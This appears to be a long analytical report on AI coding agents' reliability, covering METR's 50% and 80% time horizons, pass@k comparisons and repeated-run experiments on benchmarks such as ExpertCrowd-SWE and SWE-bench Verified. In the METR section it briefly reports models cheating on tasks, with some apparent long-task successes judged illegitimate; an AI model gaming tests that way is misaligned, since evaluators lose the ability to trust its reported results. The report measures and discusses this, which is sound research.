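The trained agent led the base model by 11 percentage points on one attempt and by 14 on eight, so the base model was not catching up over that range. One reason is that the agent looked for the fault in more places after the imitation stage. However, many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so eight may be too few to tell. Varying the instructions also helped the base model a lot. With eight different sets of instructions, it solved 61% of all 500 issues at least once, about the same as the trained agent's share of the 270, although the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve many of the issues that the agent seemed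 to learn to solve. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for larger features, the agent solved no tasks even after training.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a training-data company, trained a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks from the company's own collections. An attempt earned partial credit for the share of required tests it passed, or none if it broke a feature that already worked. The model could therefore learn from a task even when no attempt solved it, as long as some scored higher than others.

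On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, the model solved none of 66 tasks before training and 5 after. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete systems, it solved 1 of 20 tasks before training and 5 after. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark only once, so abilities that look new may have existed before training. A model with a 3% chance of solving each Terminal-Bench task would score zero about 13% of the time.

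The researchers' records of failed runs suggest that the base model was often close. On DeepSWE, its typical failed run passed 86% of the required tests. In one case, the base model built almost an entire feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model passed all 137. The researchers conclude that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training taught it "a way of finishing work".

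That habit carried over to unfamiliar work. One task asked for a program to decompress files but provided no compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor to make its own test files, although none of its training tasks had involved compression. This is some evidence that companies don't have to train agents separately for every skill. But a program could still grade the finished work, so we can infer less from it about design decisions that no test can settle.

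### Limits of the test

Even 2,048 failures in a row don't prove that a model lacks an ability, since its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. With unlimited attempts, almost any model would write any given program by chance.

More attempts also make it more likely that a model solves a problem by luck. In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by a wrong argument. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems that each model had solved in one benchmark. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck does not explain the main result there. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, but if the tests are weak, a problem can count as solved because one wrong program passed in thousands of attempts.

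The comparisons over hundreds or thousands of attempts used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.7 Code has. Larger models may have a greater number of rare successes for training to build on. Training may also improve them less on easy benchmarks, where they already solve nearly every problem.

The length of software projects is the hardest problem in applying these results to software engineering. In the earlier example of a 100-step project, an agent that got each step right 90% of the time almost never finished. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it finishes 37% of the time. This would look like a new ability on a pass@k test of whole projects, although the base model could already do every step. Training that only makes old abilities steadier could therefore let agents complete projects that were practically impossible before, unless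 a project contains a step that the base model never gets right.

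## Time-horizon measurements at 50% and 80% success

METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success for most models it tests. Forecasters usually quote the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon matters more for the view that automating software engineering needs only more reliable agents.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the script in a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster.

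To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR ignores the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. If nobody completed a task, researchers estimate its length.

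Each agent then attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the results. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

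p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. If β is 0.6, halving it raises the odds by only about half. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability q gives

t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two agents with the same 50% horizon but different values of β can therefore differ a lot in how dependable they are on everyday work.

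| Agents with an 8-hour horizon at 50% | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 97% | 89% |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 20% | 30% |
| 80% horizon | 2 hours | 48 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4.8 minutes | 14 seconds |

*Calculated from METR's formula.*

The agent with the flatter curve is worse at short tasks and better at very long ones. A low β is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's routine work, but not for someone who can make many attempts at a big project. The slope also doesn't measure whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, which only repeated runs can show.

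### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Extending that trend, they expected the horizon to reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Later measurements showed faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a revised set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach the one-month horizon around September 2027, most of a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

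Some of the change in pace comes from changes in the tasks rather than the models. METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, and the revised set gave 131 days. The revision made the trend line steeper because it lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The mix changed again with the November update, which has longer and more open-ended tasks.

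METR had little choice, because the earlier task set had become too easy to measure the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that collects METR's figures, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cheating by models had also become a serious problem. In June 2026, METR calculated a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

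### Whether the gap has widened

In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025) passed on METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. They were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. Six months later, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew only about two and a half times. This looks like good evidence for the middle position, that agents learn to do long tasks occasionally much sooner than they learn to do them reliably.

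However, the two pairs of figures are not comparable, because GPT-5's come from the old tasks. On the revised set, its 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. The first figures for Opus 4.6 were also wrong, because a penalty term in METR's software made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models and generally shortened the 80% horizons. After METR corrected the error on March 3, 2026, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon became about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

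That is still a ratio of ten, but no other recent model's ratio comes close. Metavert took the following horizons from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
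| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold and the 80% horizon 3.8-fold. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and the two doubled every 204 and 207 days. But the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so a moderate change in the ratio between the two horizons could go undetected.

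A March 2026 note from METR helps explain why Opus 4.6 stands out. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If an agent fails a few of them, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In the note, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and almost doubled its 80% horizon to more than two hours.

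The longest tasks had a large effect too. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5 on several machine-learning tasks that METR had made public. Without the public tasks, its 50% horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. The author notes that the model seems to do particularly well on this type of work in general, and suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

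Another method in the note gives every model the same slope. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other method compared there. For Opus 4.6, it gives horizons of about 8.4 hours at 50% success and 1.6 hours at 80%, a ratio of about five. In an October 2026 study, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

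If all models have the same slope, they also have the same ratio between their 50% and 80% horizons. The success of this method means that METR's tasks contain too little information to show that one model's ratio differs from another's, though it doesn't prove that the ratio is constant. The apparent widening in early 2026 is most likely an artifact.

METR reads both horizons off one curve with two parameters, so they are not separate measurements. This also weakens METR's statement that the trends at 50% and 80% are "very similar". A researcher writing for METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and points out that if a model improves on tasks it completes 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall. This can happen even if the model gets no worse at shorter tasks.

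These figures suggest that the 50% horizon has stayed roughly five or six times as long as the 80% horizon. That is about two and a half doublings, so at November's pace the 80% horizon is about nine months behind. The best public models would then have an 80% horizon of around five hours on METR's new tasks, and would reach 27 hours in the second half of 2027. This fits the claim that models will later succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they now succeed 50% of the time. These estimates would be wrong if the new tasks produce a different slope.

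Forecasts of the 80% horizon have been both too high and too low. A reader who replied to tdo took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the forecasting model behind AI 2027, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right about 2025, since GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes by December. But Mythos Preview reached about three hours four months later.

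### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

An 80% success rate is far too low to fully automate many kinds of work. The METR researcher thinks some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, because an error would do serious harm or be hard to notice. METR doesn't publish a horizon for that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 varied tasks, almost free of faults, in each range of task lengths.

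The figure of 300 makes sense statistically, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks in a row. With 100 tasks that chance is 37%, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of a lower failure rate. METR's whole set before November had 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours in length. Running each task hundreds of times would not help much, because the agent might pass every run and still fail at a type of task not in the set.

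Finding enough fault-free tasks may be even harder than finding enough tasks. METR built its original set of 170 tasks with care, but when it revised the set, it removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third of the total. It did so mostly because the instructions were confusing, cheating was easy or the scoring was wrong.

Without direct measurements, a 99% horizon can only be estimated by extending the fitted curve, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the slope. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while a fit to the same runs with a shared slope implies about two minutes. The standard curve also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may be false even for people. The March note cites research that found people fail at trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1% of the time.

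METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%. If so, and if β is about 0.8, the 99% horizon is about 300 times shorter than the 50% horizon and would reach any given length about two and a half years later. But METR's evidence is that the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, and both are read from the same fitted curve. If 2% of tasks at every length need something agents can't do, success can't reach 99% at any length, and the 99% horizon will stay at zero however fast the other two grow.

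### How reliable the task lengths are

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from one or two people or from an estimate. According to a calculation in the March note, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The times for long tasks are the least certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

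These errors do not cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will include some that took one person unusually long or that a researcher overestimated. An agent that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed. The note estimates that correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although the uncertainty is very large, and would raise 80% horizons by perhaps a fifth. Both changes would further narrow the gap between the two horizons.

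METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long tasks take, which makes agents' measured time horizons shorter. If one engineer finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after five, METR records two hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account makes agents' horizons 28–47% longer. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the margins of error by 14%.

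If estimates of task length are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. Errors that affect only the longest tasks matter more, because only the newest models complete those tasks. The METR researcher reports a colleague's concern that if staff have consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, METR could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

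METR also assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of all 26 systems. The new curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. They level off between 2 and 30 minutes. For six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% margins.

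The flat stretch also makes the two horizons harder to compare, because within it a slight difference in ability can move a horizon most of the way from 2 minutes to 30. GPT-5's first 80% horizon, 25 minutes, was inside that stretch, while its 50% horizon was well above it. The newer models' 80% horizons are all above 30 minutes, where the relationship is closer to a straight line, so the ratios between their 50% and 80% horizons are probably more meaningful than those of models from 2025.

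### Comparing agents with people instead of a fixed standard

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that 50% and 80% are arbitrary standards because people don't meet them on long tasks either. Based on a curve fitted to their results, METR's human testers succeeded on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post proposes defining an agent's time horizon as the longest task length at which it is still more reliable than METR's testers. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon at the time.

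The new horizon is the length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. If people have a 50% horizon H and a slope B, the curves cross where (h/t)^β = (H/t)^B, which gives

log t = (β log h − B log H) / (β − B)

People's success falls more slowly with length, so B is smaller than β. As agents' curves flatten, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. After that, the agent is more reliable than people at every length. The post found that this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's horizon over the same period. It projected that agents would pass METR's testers at all lengths in September 2026, or in April 2027 if better-motivated people would have succeeded on 80% of the 16-hour tasks.

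The dates are very uncertain. The formula divides by the difference between two slopes, and the slope is the least certain part of METR's fit. According to an addendum to the post, Opus 4.5's slope had already effectively caught up with the human one. However, the shared-slope results suggest that differences in slope between models are mostly noise. The human curve is also unreliable, because METR's testers had little incentive to finish long tasks and did not know the code beforehand.

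The testers' 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, together with the 22% figure, implies an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes, some 13 times shorter. This gap is wider than that of any model in the table. As with the hazard rates discussed earlier, it may partly come from combining people of different skill. But since the testers also had a large gap, a large gap alone can't show that agents lack something people have.

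### What a smooth trend can show about missing abilities

The steady rise in horizons could reflect new capabilities as well as better reliability. METR's 228 tasks call on many different skills, so an agent that suddenly gains a new skill will pass a few more tasks, and its average will rise slightly. A long series of such gains would look like a smooth curve.

Kwa and colleagues saw signs of both kinds of progress in a sample of failed runs. In 12 of its 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to greater reliability and to better reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

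The 80% horizon is some evidence against large missing abilities. If a quarter of the tasks at every length required something agents could never do, no agent could succeed more than 75% of the time, even on short tasks. The 50% horizon could keep growing, but the 80% horizon would stall. It has risen to about three hours, so any such class of tasks must be fairly small within METR's set. However, a class that made up 2% of the tasks would be too small to detect from the 80% horizon and would still rule out full automation.

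METR's set may also contain fewer such tasks than real engineering does. The METR researcher says its designers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, so a task that needs an ability nobody expects soon is less likely to be included. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions under which a time horizon is a valid measure of ability. The first is that the tasks represent real ones. They assume that the first three hold and test only the last two, which concern how human time relates to difficulty. Re-analyzing METR's data can't show whether models have an ability that its tasks don't require.

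Kwa and colleagues looked more directly for missing abilities by rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the others, with no sign of a plateau. This favors the reliability view, but a program could score all of these tasks, so the result is less informative about work that depends on judgment, where models are weaker.

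Another test used requests from METR's own codebase. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to complete them as the code's maintainers did, and agents' success matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, a maintainer could do it in 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The gap between contractors and maintainers is one measure of what people learn on the job, and a rising horizon doesn't show that agents are learning it too. This gap may partly explain why Naam found much shorter horizons in company records.

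A time-horizon trend can hide a weakness, as the software trend did with models' poor vision. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. But horizons in the other fields were also growing exponentially, so agents were far behind on this kind of work but still improving.

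## Experiments that run the same coding task many times

Giving an agent the same task several times is the most direct test of whether it lacks only reliability. The agent may solve the task in every run, in some runs or in none. Solving it only in some runs shows that the agent has the ability but isn't reliable. If the agent never solves the task, it needs something other than reliability, unless the task is faulty. If agents lacked only reliability, there would be almost no tasks that they never solved.

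The groups also show how much consistency alone could achieve. If an agent always solved the tasks that it now sometimes solves, its score would be

always + sometimes = 100% − never

which is the share of tasks it has solved at least once (its pass@k). No further gain is possible without solving tasks from the "never" group.

On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, sometimes solved about a third, and never solved the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, about 97% of the tasks would have ended up in the "sometimes" group after METR's usual six runs. If GPT-5 had always solved the tasks it sometimes solved, it would have succeeded on about two-thirds of these tasks instead of about half, which would have removed a third of its failures. The other failures were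 on tasks it never solved.

### Seven models on 100 engineering tasks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* provides the same kind of data for much newer models. Its 100 tasks come from 17 engineers in the network of Toptal, a company that supplies freelancers. The engineers wrote requests for changes to codebases they knew well, then wrote the solutions themselves. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. The solutions are unpublished, so models can't have memorized them.

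A typical task has about ten checks, which earn partial credit. If a run fails a check that the task's author marked as essential, its score stays below 100%. Some tasks also set the score to zero under certain conditions, such as when the agent edits the project's own tests. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the author's solution scored 100% and the untouched code scored 0%. In October 2026, they ran each of seven models five times on each task, with up to 1,000 steps per run. The table counts a task as solved only if the run earned full credit.

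| Model | Always | Sometimes | Never | Average | With perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 38 | 53 | 26.6% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 21 | 64 | 23.4% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 24 | 75 | 8.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 8 | 90 | 3.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 9 | 91 | 3.0% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0 | 5 | 95 | 1.0% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 1.0% | 4% |

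*Number of tasks out of 100 (99 for Gemini), calculated from the published counts.*

If each model always solved the tasks that it solved at least once in five runs, Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise by about 20 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra's by 13. These are large gains, but both models would still fail more than half of the tasks. Only 28% of Opus 5.5's failed runs and 16% of GPT-6 Astra's were on tasks that the model solved in another run. The rest were on tasks that it never solved.

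But the models often came close on those tasks. Opus 5.5's best of five runs on each task scored an average of 80.9% across all 100 tasks. Since its best run scored 100% on 47 tasks, its best runs on the other 53 must have averaged about 64%. The same calculation gives 55% for GPT-6 Astra on its 64 unsolved tasks.

Some of these near misses may come from unreliability on individual checks. Suppose a task has ten checks and an agent passes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass all ten in only 11% of runs, so more than half of all five-run sets would contain no full success. Its scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Across repeated runs of the same task, Opus 5.5's scores had an average standard deviation of 13.6 points, but GPT-6 Astra's had only 7.3. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra tends to miss the same checks in every run, although the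 comparison is rough because real checks differ in weight and difficulty.

A model may do well on a task that another model never solves. Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs of a task about canceling jobs in Asynq, a system for running jobs in the background. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6% on it. Opus 5.5, in turn, fully solved at least 38 of the tasks that DeepSeek never solved. Many of the tasks that weaker models fail therefore don't require a breakthrough, since an existing model can do them. The two leading models also have different strengths. Twenty tasks were always solved by at least one of them, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

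Some tasks were too hard for every model. On one, extending a compiler called CirC, all seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task is possible, since the author solved it.

The "never" group is probably larger here than in everyday engineering, because the researchers chose tasks that were hard for current models. Four of the same models scored 71–72% on DeepSWE, another benchmark of original tasks. The researchers also discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. An unattended agent that runs out of steps has failed, so the table may make these models look slightly more reliable than they are.

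### How the number of runs changes the groups

With more runs, some tasks would move from "never" to "sometimes". An agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 43% chance of failing it in all of eight runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that one small model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all of its first eight runs. The researchers then gave those 83 tasks eight more runs, using two modified versions of the agent. Only seven were solved at least once, and the other 76 remained unsolved after 16 runs. Opus 5.5 might gain more from extra runs, since its failures were often near misses.

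The "always" group also shrinks with more runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of solving a task five times in a row. At the 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Some of the tasks that an agent "always" solves may therefore still have a reliability gap large enough to matter for full automation.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected ten runs per task on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It combined three models with two harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent, for 60,000 runs in total. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran three newer models three times each on game-programming tasks. The table gives the splits from both papers.

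| Model and benchmark | Runs | Always | Sometimes | Never | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, GameLogicBench | 3 | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| GLM-5.2, GameLogicBench | 3 | 22.2% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 34.7% |
| Kimi-K3, GameLogicBench | 3 | 15.3% | 36.1% | 48.6% | 34.7% |

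*Calculated from published pass@k and pass^k figures. The SWE-bench rows are estimates for five runs, based on ten.*

Perfect consistency would raise these averages by 13 to 19 points. In every row, tasks in the "never" group account for more failures than inconsistency does. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 have the same average, but Kimi-K3 would gain more from consistency.

Bjarnason and colleagues also show how a trivial difference can decide whether a run succeeds. In two runs of a task in the web framework Django, both with random sampling turned off, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, it continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

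Turning off random sampling did not make agents reliable. Scores still varied between runs by about as much as before, and the coding-trained model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness (the program that runs the model as an agent). The choice of harness mattered more for Devstral-2. With sampling off, it solved 63.8% of tasks on a single attempt in one harness but only 35.4% in the other. Given five attempts in the worse harness, it solved 60.3% at least once. Its lower single-attempt score there therefore came mostly from inconsistency rather than lost ability, and switching harnesses largely removed that inconsistency.

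### Agents that repeat the same mistake

Some tasks stay in the "never" group because the agent makes the same mistake every time. *Confident and Wrong* examined this by running four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its fixes were wrong.

In one task, Astropy, a software library for astronomers, silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The right fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude 4.5 Sonnet only added a warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. More generally, an agent's five wrong fixes for a task were far more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks. That comparison is biased toward the theory, because any two fixes for the same bug tend to change the same part of the code.

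More attempts don't help with this kind of error, and simple instructions didn't help either. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without extra instructions, 46.0% when it was asked to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. In a separate trial, agents received a report of a bug that had already been fixed. All four models edited the code that was already correct in 60–90% of runs.

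*Confident and Wrong* concludes that almost every task either succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Its figures for GPT-5 suggest that mixed results are more common than that. GPT-5 solved 31 of the 50 tasks at least once, and it succeeded in 111 of the 155 runs on those tasks. Each of these tasks had at most four failures, so the 44 failed runs must involve at least 11 tasks, or 22% of the 50. If GPT-5 had solved all 31 tasks in every run, its score would have risen from 44% to 62%.

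Some of the repeated failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Eight of the tasks were never solved by any model, which could mean that they are very hard or that their tests are wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* notes that OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found serious problems with the tests or instructions in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorized some of the solutions, which could make the "always" group too large.

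Some models repeated mistakes much less often than others. Llama 4 submitted a wrong fix in all five runs on 33 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's count is low partly because it gave up more often. On one task, it repeated the same searches until it ran out of steps in all five runs, while Claude and GPT-5 solved the task every time. These differences suggest that ordinary training can remove many consistent errors, but they don't show that it can remove all of them.

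### Separating systematic errors from random ones

Sorting tasks into three groups treats an agent that succeeds once in five runs the same as one that succeeds four times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a finer measure. They divided a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a task's tests passed in each run, usually over at least 30 runs. Suppose a test passes with probability p, and score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

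random share of error = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

Random error makes up 90% of the total error on a test that passes nine times in ten, but nearly all of the error is systematic on a test that almost never passes.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on SWE-bench. Randomness accounted for a larger share of the error on tasks where agents took more actions. The same was true of longer runs of the same task, even though longer and shorter runs scored about the same. This favors the reliability view, since it suggests that another attempt might more often avoid the failures on longer work. It also fits a weak pattern in *Confident and Wrong*, where agents tended to take fewer steps on tasks where they repeatedly submitted wrong fixes. An agent that settles on a wrong interpretation early finishes quickly and makes the same mistake next time.

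Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level of a general-knowledge test. The random share of the error fell with model size on easy questions, but it stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones because systematic errors shrank faster than random ones. If this also holds for software engineering, future agents will increasingly be able to solve a task but not solve it every time. The evidence is thin because the trend on hard questions was noisy and the models had at most 32 billion parameters.

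Averaging several answers made o4-mini more consistent on a science test. With E answers, the variance fell to about 1/E of the original, but the bias did not change. Like voting on single steps, averaging helps only if the agent is usually right. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 46% of its runs on the tasks it sometimes solved, so making it repeat its usual result on each task might hardly change its score. To reach 47%, it would have to choose its best result each time, which requires a way to recognize that result, such as a good set of tests.

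### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly and measure it with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in data format.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results.
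- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They also reworded each task's instructions in five ways and made tool calls fail at random. Accuracy rose steadily over this period, much faster than overall reliability. Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The models' average confidence moved closer to their actual accuracy, but on one benchmark their confidence scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

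Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, neither of which tests software engineering. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors. GAIA is a set of 165 general-assistant questions that agents can run code to answer.

The measure of outcome consistency also hides some kinds of progress, because an agent that never solves a task gets a perfect score of 1. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score drops to 0, and it returns to 1 only when a later model always succeeds. As models improve, some tasks go from never solved to sometimes solved while others go from sometimes solved to always solved, so the average can stay flat even if agents are becoming more reliable at the tasks they can do.

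Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be consistent, but point out that current models are far from that. Until models reach it, one that always fails on the same known tasks is safer to use than an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably, because a company can avoid giving it those tasks.

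*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently agents maintain software. Each of its 188 tasks required an agent to improve existing Python code without changing what it does, for example by documenting it or simplifying its logic. The researchers ran eight combinations of agent and model five times on each task. If an output was valid Python and passed checks that important behavior was unchanged, a program used 92 rules to measure how much the code had improved.

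Across the five runs of OpenAI's Codex, the share of valid outputs that passed the behavior checks ranged from 62.7% to 68.6%, while the improvement score for those outputs ranged only from 12.4 to 13.4. Xue and colleagues conclude that runs differ mostly in whether they produce a usable result, not in how good that result is.

This conclusion depends on comparing the standard deviations of two measures with different averages. Codex's pass rate and improvement score both had a standard deviation of about 3% of their average. Both measures are also averaged over the whole benchmark, so an agent could do better on one task and worse on another without changing them. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but its overall score varied least.

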